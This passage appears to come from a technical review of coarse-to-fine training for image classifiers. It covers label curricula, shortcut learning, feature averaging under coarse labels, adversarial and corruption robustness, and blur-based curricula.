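*HCL-FF* (2026) applies the coarse-to-fine idea across network depth instead of training time. It builds its class hierarchy from classifier weights, much as Stretcu and colleagues do, but trains the network's early layers on broad groups and its last layer on the original classes. Its results are therefore not evidence about training on coarse labels first and fine labels afterward.

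### When the clusters follow the shortcut

On Shapes, the automatic hierarchy most often separated the classes by colour first. The next level separated circles and ellipses from polygons. Colour was part of the label, so the first stage taught the network a feature it needed. Colour couldn't distinguish the ten shapes within each colour, so the network had to learn shape in the later stages.

Colour could be the shortcut in another task, where the network had to name only the shape and each shape usually appeared in a particular colour. If the hierarchy again followed colour, the first stage would train the network to use that shortcut.

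Some of the CIFAR-100 clusters also follow appearance more than meaning. Stretcu and colleagues mention that lamp was grouped with cup and skyscraper with rocket, and see such pairs as a reason to let the model choose the groups. At the middle level, the fish were split across three clusters. Aquarium fish were grouped with five kinds of flower, trout with mushrooms, kangaroos, tigers and leopards, and flatfish, rays and sharks with turtles, dolphins and whales. Bright colours may explain the cluster of aquarium fish and flowers, and blue water may explain the cluster of sea animals, although shape or texture could also explain both. If the sea animals were grouped because of the water, a network can recognise their cluster from the water alone.

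A small example shows how much the grouping can matter, though its numbers are assumed and no experiment has confirmed it. The example has four equally common classes, which are cow, tractor, camel and jeep. Cows and tractors appear on grass 95% of the time and on sand 5% of the time. These percentages are reversed for camels and jeeps.

Bits measure how much information the background gives about a label, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If the coarse stage groups cow and tractor against camel and jeep, the background identifies the group 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits, so the background gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the coarse stage groups animals against vehicles, each group appears on grass half the time, so the background gives no information about the group.

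| Coarse grouping | Accuracy from background alone | Information about the coarse label | Further information in the fine stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, camel / tractor, jeep | 50% | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Cow, tractor / camel, jeep | 95% | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| Cow, jeep / camel, tractor | 50% | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

The grouping determines when the background's information becomes useful, but the total is always 0.71 bits because the background predicts the original four classes equally well however they are grouped.

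Learning to separate animals from vehicles first may not stop a network from using the background to tell cows from camels. The network can't use the background in the coarse stage, so it has to learn what animals look like. But features that all animals share don't help with the fine task, whereas the background does 95% of the time. The network could keep every feature it learned in the coarse stage, add the rule "an animal on sand is a camel", and still be right on 95% of the training images. It would label every cow on sand "camel" instead of "jeep", so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. To prevent this error, the coarse stage would have to teach details such as horns and humps, which the coarse labels don't require.

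Grouping cow with tractor and camel with jeep encourages the shortcut early in training. A network can solve most of the coarse task by distinguishing green backgrounds from yellow ones, and in the fine stage it only has to tell animals from vehicles. It may learn the same faulty rule as before, but it will have relied on the background from the beginning. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model, the early push towards a shortcut is proportional to ½ minus the shortcut's error rate. That difference would be 0.45 for this grouping and zero for animals against vehicles.

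The third grouping, cow and jeep against camel and tractor, shows that hiding the shortcut isn't enough. Neither the background nor whether the object is an animal or a vehicle predicts the coarse label by itself. A network must combine the two or recognise the individual objects, so the first task may be harder than a coarse stage should be. In a similar case, clusters of dissimilar classes brought no gain on Shapes.

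The algorithm could choose the harmful grouping by itself. Suppose the baseline's last layer uses two features: one is positive for grass and negative for sand, and the other is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. A baseline that relies mainly on the background might have these weights:

- cow (3, 1)
- tractor (3, −1)
- camel (−3, 1)
- jeep (−3, −1)

The cosine similarity between cow and tractor is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and between cow and camel it is −0.8, so the algorithm would group the classes by background. If the baseline relied mainly on the object instead, with weights such as (1, 3) for cow and (−1, 3) for camel, it would group the animals together. So the curriculum would reinforce the shortcut exactly when the baseline already depended on it. This too is an inference, since Stretcu and colleagues didn't test a dataset with a known shortcut. A different baseline design might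 not help much, because they found that class similarities were mostly consistent across network types and so may largely reflect the data.

The algorithm allows a trainer to supply a hierarchy by hand. A trainer who knows the shortcut can easily calculate how much information it gives about each possible coarse label, which would rule out the worst groupings before training. If the shortcut is unknown, a sensible taxonomy doesn't guarantee a good grouping. Related animals often share a habitat, so the background may predict their coarse label.

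Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, explain why labels alone can't solve the problem of spurious correlations. If every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels are the same whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds, so the network can't determine from them which task is intended.

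Liu and colleagues supply the missing information through the name of the broader category, "bird". Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to find the parts of each picture that match that word. It then splits the classifier's features into two sets, steering one towards those parts and the other towards the rest of the picture, and uses only the first set to make the final predictions. The word "bird" applies equally to every image, so it can't favour waterbirds over landbirds. Liu and colleagues report that the method outperformed strong baselines on several tests of shortcut learning, without any labels for the background. The method has no coarse training stage, and it depends on what the word means. A label curriculum discards that meaning, because the network receives "animal" only as a set of class numbers.

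## How coarse labels affect features and adversarial robustness

Coarse labels hide the differences within a class, so training on them does less to make a network learn those differences. In one simplified setting, a network trained on coarse labels is provably easier to attack than one trained on fine labels, which counts against the coarse-to-fine hypothesis. But a label curriculum ends on fine labels, so its effect on robustness depends largely on what the network retains from the coarse stage.

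### Why merged classes lead to averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse data that fall into k clusters. Each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to its cluster's centre. The centres, μ₁ to μₖ, all have length √d and are at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues then merge the clusters into two classes of similar size. For instance, cows, camels, tractors and jeeps could each form a cluster, with animals and vehicles as the merged classes.

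The network has one hidden layer. Half of its neurons count towards the first class and half towards the second. Only the hidden layer trains, by gradient descent from very small random weights. At each step, a neuron's weight along the centre of one of its own class's clusters grows in proportion to three things:

- the squared length of that centre;
- the number of examples in the cluster to which the neuron responds;
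- how far the network still is from classifying those examples confidently.

The cluster centres in a class have the same length by assumption, and after the first step each neuron responds to every training example of its own class. Li and colleagues also prove that the network's confidence rises almost evenly across the examples. An animal neuron's weights along the cow centre and the camel centre therefore grow at nearly the same rate, and the neuron ends up pointing roughly halfway between them. Every animal neuron learns this same average. The resulting network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem.

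When the network is trained to name the cluster instead of the class, each neuron ends up pointing at a single cluster centre. Each cluster has its own output, with its own neurons. Training on a picture of a camel raises the camel output and lowers the cow output, which pushes the cow neurons away from the camel centre until they stop responding to camels. To get a two-class answer, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of the clusters in each class.

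### How small a change fools the averaged classifier

A short calculation explains the averaged network's weakness. Suppose each class contains k/2 clusters, and let P and Q be the sums of the cluster centres in the first and second classes. The averaged network chooses the first class if P·x is larger than Q·x, and the second if Q·x is larger.

1. Start at a cluster centre in the first class, x = μ₁. The centres are at right angles, so P·μ₁ = d and Q·μ₁ = 0. The classifier is right by a margin of d.
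2. Subtract a small multiple t of every centre in the first class, and add the same multiple of every centre in the second. The change is −t(P − Q).
3. The first value falls to d − t(k/2)d, and the second rises to t(k/2)d. They are equal at t = 1/k, and any larger change flips the answer.
4. P − Q is a sum of k perpendicular pieces of length √d, so its length is √(kd). Multiplying by 1/k gives a change of length √(d/k).

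In their simulations, Li and colleagues used d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and k = 10. The averaged classifier's prediction then flips at a distance of 17.5. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so the prediction of a classifier that assigned each input to the nearest centre would flip at half that distance, √(d/2), or 39.2. No classifier can exceed 39.2 at both centres.

The attack works because it moves the input a little in ten directions at once, and the averaged neurons add up all ten movements. A network with one neuron per cluster easily withstands the same change. At t = 1/10, its response to the correct centre falls only to 0.9d, while its response to each of the five wrong centres rises to 0.1d.

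Li and colleagues prove both parts of this comparison for trained networks. Once perturbations reach the order of √(d/k), the two-label network's robust accuracy is close to zero. The network trained on cluster labels keeps nearly perfect robust accuracy for perturbations up to a fixed fraction of √d, regardless of the number of clusters. The gap therefore widens as the number of clusters per class grows.

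However, the proof has loose constants and guarantees robustness only up to √d/10. In the ten-cluster example this is 5.5, well below the 17.5 at which even the averaged classifier flips. The guarantee exceeds √(d/k) only with more than 100 clusters. The proof also requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, far beyond the sizes in the simulations. For ten clusters, the evidence that fine labels help comes from the experiments.

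### Tests with two labels and with ten

The simulated networks behaved as the theory predicts. With two labels, each neuron lined up about equally with all five centres of its class, in effect averaging them, while with ten labels it lined up with only one. The averaging persisted when the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 50,000, and when the centres were unequal in length or not quite perpendicular. It depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

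Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the simulated data, still with two labels. It partly separated the features and made the network much more robust, though slightly less robust than ordinary training with ten labels did.

For real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. One network for each dataset learned a two-label task, telling odd digits from even ones in MNIST or the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10. A second network for each dataset learned the usual ten classes. They converted its ten scores into a two-class answer by adding the five scores for one side and subtracting the five for the other. They then attacked all the networks with PGD at increasing perturbation sizes. The ten-label networks had higher robust accuracy on both datasets, whether the attack limited the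 total length of the change or the largest change to any pixel.

This is direct evidence that finer labels can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial training. However, Li and colleagues used only PGD on the real images, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap. They also merged dissimilar classes, while a curriculum would normally merge similar ones. Each merged class mixes animals with vehicles, because one contains the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and the other contains the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

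Similarity within a class should make averaging less harmful. Suppose that any two centres in the same class have a cosine similarity of c, while centres in different classes are still perpendicular. Repeating the calculation above gives a flipping distance of

√( d · (1 + (k/2 − 1)c) / k ).

With ten clusters and c = 0.5, this is 30.4 instead of 17.5. When c = 1, it reaches its maximum of 39.2 because the clusters in each class are identical. No experiment has checked these numbers, but they suggest that a coarse class of cows and goats would do less damage than one of cows and airplanes.

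In a deep network, the classifier can average features that the earlier layers still represent separately. Li and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only that part, so it received the same features whichever labels they used. When they trained it with two labels, the new neurons averaged the five classes under each label, but with ten labels they mostly kept the classes separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar pattern with shortcuts, where much of the damage was in the final layer.

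### What a coarse first stage might leave behind

A label curriculum and ordinary training both end on the full set of fine labels, so feature averaging is no reason to expect the curriculum to produce a more robust network. At best, the fine stage would undo the averaging, and the two networks would be equally robust.

The fine stage may not completely undo the averaging from the coarse stage. Li and colleagues describe a network that labels every cluster correctly but is still fragile. Its output for cluster j responds to μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in the same merged class. At a cow centre, the cow output is 2d, the camel output is d and the vehicle outputs are zero. The cow output wins by a wide margin and the training loss is almost zero, so further training would hardly change the network. But every output still contains the sum over its merged class, which an attacker can exploit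 as before.

The table below compares the size of the smallest change that flips each classifier's prediction at an exact cluster centre when d = 3,072. The middle row uses 2√(d/(k + 6)), the result of applying the calculation above to this network.

| What each output responds to | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| The averaged centres only | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Its own centre plus the averaged centres | 27.7 | 10.8 |
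| Its own centre only | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Starting with coarse labels might produce a network like the one in the middle row. In the coarse stage, the loss depends only on each group's total probability, so the outputs in a group could all end up responding to the group's average. Suppose a group has five classes and its outputs respond equally to all five centres when the fine stage begins. For each example, the fine loss then pushes the correct output up by 0.8 units and the other four down by 0.2 each. These changes sum to zero, so the group's total response stays the same while the correct output rises above the others.

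The averaged part disappears only if the four wrong outputs fall to zero. As the correct output pulls ahead, the network becomes more confident and the training updates shrink. After a long coarse stage that left a strong shared response, training could nearly stop before the wrong outputs reach zero, though after a short one they may get there quickly. Training on fine labels from the start avoids the problem because the shared response starts out tiny, and Li and colleagues' proof for fine labels relies on those small starting weights.

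This argument is an untested inference from a simplified model. In their attacks, Li and colleagues compared networks trained on two labels with networks trained on ten, but they did not train any network on two labels and then ten. If the argument is right, Stretcu and colleagues' curriculum should be at relatively low risk, because it merges similar classes and usually spends only 5–10% of training on the coarse levels. A direct test would vary the length of the coarse stage and compare each network's robust accuracy with that of a network trained on fine labels throughout.

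### Rare features and the images that need them

Coarse labels can also cause errors without an adversarial attack. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. Some features, such as ear shape, are common to most cats, while others are specific to one breed. Most images show both kinds, but a hard image, such as a close-up of fur, shows only the breed-specific feature.

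In Hong and colleagues' model, every cat image contains the common feature, the ears, while each breed's feature appears only in images of that breed. If there are 50 equally common breeds, each breed's feature appears in one cat image in 50. When the labels are just "cat" and "dog", the neurons that detect a breed's feature therefore grow about 50 times more slowly than those that detect the ears. Once the network can classify the training images by their ears, the loss is small and learning slows, leaving the breed detectors too weak to affect its predictions. Hong and colleagues prove that such a network almost never errs on easy images but keeps a substantial error rate on hard ones for any realistic training time.

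With breed labels, both kinds of feature appear equally often within each class, so their detectors grow at similar rates. The network then does well on hard images too. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their proof exaggerates the difference because its training data contain no hard images.

Hong and colleagues call reliance on the common feature a shortcut, but ear shape still predicts the label in deployment, so it is a core feature. Their theory therefore shows that coarse labels can narrow the set of core features a network learns. It doesn't cover misleading backgrounds, although a network that has learned few core features may be more vulnerable to them.

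The experiments used 500,000 photographs of living things from iNaturalist, a collection with a biological hierarchy of labels. Hong and colleagues first trained ResNet-34 networks on labels from one level of the hierarchy, then trained them further and tested them on the 11 broadest groups. Networks that used the 11 groups in both stages had an error rate of 5.25%. The rate fell to 5.10% with 51 classes in the first stage and 4.79% with 1,103, then rose slightly to 4.84% with 6,485.

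Finer labels helped only when they were meaningful. When Hong and colleagues assigned classes at random, the error was between 6.1% and 6.6%, worse than with no finer labels. Training on clusters that an algorithm found across the whole dataset also gave higher errors than training on the 11 groups, at 5.4% to 5.6%. A single round of training on the 11 groups gave an error of about 5.9%, so adding a second round on the same labels reduced the error more than switching the first round to 1,103 classes did.

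These networks went from fine labels to coarse ones, the reverse of a coarse-to-fine curriculum. The results therefore don't show that a coarse first stage harms a network that later learns the fine classes. In a curriculum, learning each breed's features lowers the training loss once the fine labels are introduced. The theory predicts only that those features will be weak when the fine stage begins.

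Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels*, measured how much fine detail a network retains after training on coarse labels. They froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer to recognise the fine classes. The middle layers still distinguished the fine classes well, but fine detail declined with depth, most of all in the deepest layer. A fine stage may therefore need to rebuild mainly the last part of the network.

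Coarse labels need not cause this loss if another training objective makes the network learn detail. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier method that combined coarse labels with training on similarities between images. On CIFAR-100, given one labelled example per fine class, it beat a baseline pretrained on fine labels by about five points or more. A curriculum could add a similar objective to its coarse stage, but the effect on adversarial robustness would need testing.

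### When fine labels don't help

The benefit of fine labels depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and how the classes are grouped. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* divided eight classes from each of several image datasets into two groups of four. It compared a network trained on the two group labels with one trained on all eight classes, whose probabilities were summed within each group to give a two-group answer.

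With handwritten Japanese characters and a network of ten hidden neurons, fine labels gave better test accuracy only when there were few training examples. With more data, the network trained on fine labels began to make errors on its training set, and its test accuracy fell below that of the network trained on coarse labels. It was using its limited capacity on distinctions that the two-group task didn't require. Larger networks benefited more from fine labels, and the same pattern appeared with digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. The exception was AlexNet, a deep network whose advantage from fine labels shrank again when it had very many parameters for each training image.

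The researchers explain the effect of grouping by what they call boundary redundancy, the extent to which separating the fine classes requires boundaries that the coarse task doesn't need. If cats and dogs are in one group and cars and trucks in the other, the coarse task doesn't require telling cats from dogs. On tasks like this, a network trained on fine labels never beat one trained on coarse labels. If cats and trucks are in one group and dogs and cars in the other, the network has to tell cats from dogs anyway, and fine labels consistently helped.

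The researchers then built artificial data in which they could control this redundancy. The points lay on eight concentric circles that alternated between two coarse classes. When each circle had its own fine label, the fine and coarse boundaries coincided, and fine labels never reduced accuracy. When the researchers mixed several fine labels on each circle, the benefit of fine labels shrank, and with enough data the network did better with coarse labels.

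These experiments measured ordinary accuracy, but they are relevant to the attacks by Li and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 task in those attacks put cats and dogs in opposite coarse classes, and did the same with automobiles and trucks. Fine labels improve accuracy most for groupings like these, where averaging dissimilar classes should also do the most harm. It is still unknown whether fine labels also improve robustness when the task is to tell animals from vehicles. That answer would be more relevant to a label curriculum, which usually merges similar classes.

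### Coarse pretraining and changed data

The closest test of a coarse first stage followed by a fine one comes from research on robustness to changes in data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) first trained networks on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), merging the classes to varying degrees, down to as few as five. All the networks then learned to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

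One test set came from the same cameras as the training photographs, and the other from different cameras. Accuracy is usually lower on the new cameras, but networks that do well on the familiar ones tend to do well on the new ones too. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness, which is how much better a network did on the new cameras than expected from its accuracy on the familiar ones. This separates robustness to a change of cameras from general accuracy. A network could easily use a camera's fixed background as a shortcut, although the test doesn't isolate that cause.

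Coarser labels in the first stage made the final networks less robust. The effect was small at first:

- Pretraining on all 1,000 classes gave the best results.
- With 232 classes, robustness fell slightly, and it fell no further with 85 or 37.
- With 17 classes, there was another noticeable drop.
- With only five, the networks were still much more robust than networks without pretraining.

Merging the 5,089 classes of iNaturalist into 13 had a similar effect. All the networks had the same fine task in the second stage, so the comparison shows that effects of a coarse first stage can persist through fine training. However, the effect here is the opposite of what the coarse-to-fine hypothesis predicts.

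The amount of data mattered more than the labels. Pretraining on a random sample of 25,000 ImageNet images gave a clear benefit, while 5,000 gave roughly none. When Ramanujan and colleagues kept the number of images fixed, using a quarter as many classes with four times as many images each left robustness the same. They dropped whole classes instead of merging them, so this result is consistent with the harm from merging.

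Unlike a label curriculum, the experiment used different photographs in its two stages, and its coarse classes weren't groups of the 182 species. Ramanujan and colleagues also compared coarse pretraining with fine pretraining, whereas the baseline for a curriculum is full training on the target task from the start. Their results are evidence against a benefit from coarse labels as such, but they can't rule out a benefit from a short coarse stage on the same images.

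### Nested networks that learn in stages

Some researchers have reported that adding coarse labels makes a network that predicts fine classes more robust. Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro (2020), in *Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks*, built a network with separate outputs for coarse, middle and fine classes. The network first compresses the image into a few features that predict the coarse class. It then combines these features with further information from the image to predict the middle class, and does the same again for the fine class. The final prediction combines all three outputs.

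Training moved from coarse to fine labels. In one experiment, the network trained on coarse labels for 26 passes through the data, then with middle labels added for 30 passes, and then with fine labels added for 44. The stages used different images, some of which had only coarse or middle labels.

On MNIST, Achddou and colleagues attacked a standard network and the nested network with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same amount ε. They needed ε = 0.022 to make the standard network misclassify 30% of the images and ε = 0.050 to do the same to the nested network. The nested network also required more than twice the ε at the three lower error rates they tested.

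They also strengthened each attack until the fine prediction was wrong, then checked whether the coarse one was still right. With the same attack method, the coarse prediction stayed correct for 86.8% of images in the nested network and 25.2% in the standard one. The gap was much smaller with DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary (57.2% against 44.5%). Both attacks targeted only the fine output, and an attack aimed directly at the coarse output could well have changed it more often.

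The order of training is only one possible explanation for these gains. The nested network also had a different structure, extra coarse and middle labels, and adjustments to its confidence. Several comparisons by Achddou and colleagues suggest that the structure matters a great deal. When they trained an ordinary network with three outputs in the same way as the nested one, its accuracy on the fine classes was as much as 18 points lower on the most distorted MNIST images. Removing the connections that carry extra image information to the later outputs lowered fine accuracy on the most distorted images from 53.2% to 44.0%.

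Achddou and colleagues tested the effect of order separately by training the same network on batches that mixed all three kinds of label from the start, which is close to a shuffled-order control. The staged network was substantially more accurate on both clean and distorted images, and its accuracy fluctuated less during training. They attribute this to the noisy updates that mixed batches produce. However, they didn't attack the network trained on mixed batches, so the effect of order on adversarial robustness remains unknown.

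Collecting more fine labels was sometimes a better use of resources than adding coarser ones. On CIFAR-10, the nested network learned from 10,000 images at each of the three levels and reached 77.4% accuracy on the fine classes, while a standard network with 15,000 finely labelled images reached 81.0%. Under the strongest distortion, the nested network scored 29.1% and the standard one 26.8%. The coarse and middle labels seem to have slightly improved robustness to distortion but lowered accuracy on undistorted images.

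### Separate networks for coarse and fine classes

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into the wrong coarse class, because they wanted to focus on the most serious errors. For a self-driving car, confusing a bus with a lorry may be harmless, but confusing a pedestrian with a car could be fatal.

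Their design uses one network for the coarse classes and another for the fine classes within each coarse class. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the final answer:

P(cow) = P(animal) × P(cow | animal).

Ma and colleagues adversarially trained each network separately, in a single stage and without transferring parameters between networks. They therefore did not test the effect of training order.

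Ordinary PGD was a poor test of coarse robustness because 80% of the errors it caused in a standard CIFAR-10 network stayed within the correct coarse class, such as a ship mistaken for an airplane. Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack that targeted each fine class outside the correct coarse class in turn until it succeeded. The table shows how often adversarially trained networks resisted this attack when no pixel could change by more than 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figures are for the longest version of the attack, with 200 steps per target.

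| Data | Coarse and fine classes | Single network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 and 10 | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | 5 and 25 | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 and 100 | 24.0% | 24.4% |

The gains on the two smaller tasks, CIFAR-10 and part of CIFAR-100, are large. Greater size can't explain the CIFAR-10 gain, because the separate networks had fewer parameters in total than the single network. On the part of CIFAR-100, they had slightly more. On the full CIFAR-100, the gain was four of the 1,000 images tested. Using separate networks also reduced ordinary accuracy on the fine classes, from 84.3% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 48.5% on CIFAR-100. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker, the separate networks resisted 43.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.7% for the single network.

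Without adversarial training, splitting the task into coarse and fine parts did little to improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image, as it did against a single network. On CIFAR-100, the attack failed against the separate networks at most 4% of the time at this perturbation size.

Ma and colleagues also trained a single network on coarse and fine labels together, by adding a coarse loss to the fine one during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Coarse accuracy under ordinary PGD rose from 84.1% to 87.4%, but the share of images on which the stronger attack failed fell from 77.4% to 22.3%. Achddou and colleagues measured their gain on MNIST with a one-step attack, which is weaker than ordinary PGD, so that gain could also shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

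## Training on blurred images first

Coarse-to-fine training can simplify the images by blurring them, instead of simplifying the labels by merging classes. Attackers fool ordinary networks by exploiting fine detail, so blurring looks like a more direct route to robustness than coarse labels.

### What blur removes

An image is a sum of light and dark waves of different widths. Wide, low-frequency waves carry the layout, the large shapes and the background colours. Narrow, high-frequency waves carry texture, such as fur or blades of grass. A low-pass filter keeps the wide waves and removes the narrow ones.

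Gaussian blur is a common low-pass filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and its standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets how far that average reaches. A wave that repeats every p pixels keeps this fraction of its strength:

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

A blur with σ = 2 reduces a wave that repeats every 4 pixels to less than 1% of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 pixels to 73%. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide, the blur removes the texture of an animal's coat but leaves a soft patch in the shape of the animal. The outline contains waves of every width, so it becomes less sharp but stays in the same place.

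Blurring an image removes its texture, which leaves a network little to use except shape and colour. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring only the test images, at σ = 3, gave a standard ResNet-101 a shape bias of 0.8 with no extra training. A high shape bias on blurred images therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything new about shape. Blur also leaves low-frequency shortcuts intact, such as the green of a field.

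### Low frequencies come first anyway

In *EfficientTrain*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained networks on low frequencies first to reduce computation. To check that networks learn these first anyway, they trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. During training, they tested it on one set of images with only the lower frequencies and another with only the higher ones. They chose the filters so that the finished network would score 71.3% on both sets. After 20 of the 300 passes through the data, it scored 46.9% on the low-frequency images and 23.9% on the high-frequency ones. After 100 passes, the scores were 63.1% and 53.5%.

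Wang and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the training images for the first part of training. The network trained without this filtering reached 80.3% accuracy. Networks that saw only filtered images for the first 150 passes reached 80.1% to 80.6%, depending on the strength of the filter, and those that saw them for 225 passes reached 79.4% to 80.5%. An image without high frequencies fits into fewer pixels, so the early passes can take much less computation. The full method, which also starts with weaker data augmentation, cut training time by a factor of more than 1.5 for a range of networks.

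These results support using blur to save computation, but they also give a reason to doubt that blur changes what a network learns. Early in training, the network makes little use of fine detail even when it is present, so removing that detail may not change the course of training much.

### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, proposed a blur curriculum for robustness instead of speed. They modelled it on infants, whose vision is blurry at birth and sharpens over the first few years. For CIFAR-10, their Visual Acuity Curriculum has three stages:

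1. 13 passes with every image blurred at σ = 2.
2. 27 passes mainly at σ = 1.
3. 160 passes mainly on sharp images.

The word "mainly" matters. Without reminders, the network quickly became worse at recognising blurred images once it moved on to sharp ones, so Raj and colleagues added replay. For each image, the training program picks a blur level at random from those used so far. The probability of level j is its number of passes, nⱼ, divided by the total for all levels up to the current stage:

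pⱼ = nⱼ / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

In the last stage, 20% of images are still blurred, with 6.5% (13/200) at σ = 2 and 13.5% (27/200) at σ = 1. Over the whole run, 36% are blurred. Any benefit could therefore come from starting with blur, from continuing to train on it, or from both.

Raj and colleagues tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and compression, each at five strengths. Corruption error is the average error rate over all of these, and clean error is the error rate on undamaged test images. The table shows each error first with standard training, then with the curriculum. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

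| Network and data | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| All-Conv, CIFAR-10 | 6.1% → 6.8% | 31.2% → 27.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% → 6.9% | 25.0% → 18.8% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% → 10.4% | 28.7% → 20.4% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 14.7% → 16.9% | 33.0% → 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 7.1% → 7.7% | 17.0% → 16.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 13.1% → 15.2% | 53.7% → 49.2% |
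| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 11.0% → 16.0% | 51.9% → 49.0% |

In all seven comparisons, corruption error fell and clean error rose. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, errors fell by about a quarter on corrupted images and rose by about a third on clean ones, an attractive trade-off if corrupted images are common. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, clean error rose by 5.0 points and corruption error fell by only 2.8. Corruption error fell by just 0.6 points for ConvNeXt, a more modern design that was already the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks.

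The damaged images included defocus and glass blur, which remove fine detail as Gaussian blur does, but not Gaussian blur itself. The curriculum helped with these two blurs, and with noise, snow and frost. It did worse than standard training when the damage changed brightness or contrast, which a schedule that changes only sharpness does not address.

None of these results measure shortcut learning. A noisy or foggy photograph of a cow in a field still shows the field, so a network that relies on the field can still classify the photograph correctly. Raj and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, and found that these regions were broader after the curriculum. A broader region could include more of the animal or more of the field, so breadth alone doesn't show whether the network relies less on the background.

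### Small gains against attacks

Raj and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the perturbation size common in robustness benchmarks. The results in the next table come from separate runs, so the figures for standard training and the curriculum differ slightly from those above.

| Training method | Clean error | Corruption error | PGD success rate |
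|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Curriculum by smoothing | 5.8% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial training with the curriculum | 9.0% | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The curriculum lowered the attack's success rate by four points. Adversarial training, the usual defence, lowered it by 33 points in a version that limits the total length of the perturbation. It also had lower clean and corruption errors, so the curriculum's only advantage in this comparison is that it takes less compute to train.

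Combining the two brought no further protection against attacks and raised clean error by 2.8 points. The result may be slightly worse than the attack success rates suggest. If these rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, as is common, adding the curriculum lowers the share of all images still classified correctly after the attack from about 74% to 72%.

The curriculum was more useful alongside ordinary data augmentation. When combined with AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of image changes, the curriculum reduced the attack's success rate from 52.8% to 45.8% and corruption error from 18.2% to 15.0%.

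Curriculum by smoothing blurs the network's feature maps instead of the images. Apart from adversarial training, it has the best result against PGD. Sinha, Garg and Larochelle introduced it in *Curriculum by Smoothing* (2020) to improve accuracy. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, which show where in the image each feature appears. Early in training, these maps are noisy because the layer's weights are still mostly random. Sinha and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to every layer's maps, starting at σ = 1 and multiplying σ by 0.9 every five passes through the training data. After 50 passes, σ is about 0.35 and the blur has almost no effect.

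Sinha and colleagues raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 90.2% by smoothing its feature maps, but the starting figure was low. Raj and colleagues reached 94.6% with standard training of the same design and 94.2% with smoothing, so the gain disappeared against a stronger baseline. When Sinha and colleagues blurred only the images, on a similar schedule, accuracy fell to 80.0%. They concluded that blurring the images removes information the network needs, whereas smoothing the maps mainly removes noise from untrained weights.

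Smoothing made the network harder to attack but worse on corrupted images. The Visual Acuity Curriculum greatly improved results on corrupted images but barely helped against attacks. Lower error on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

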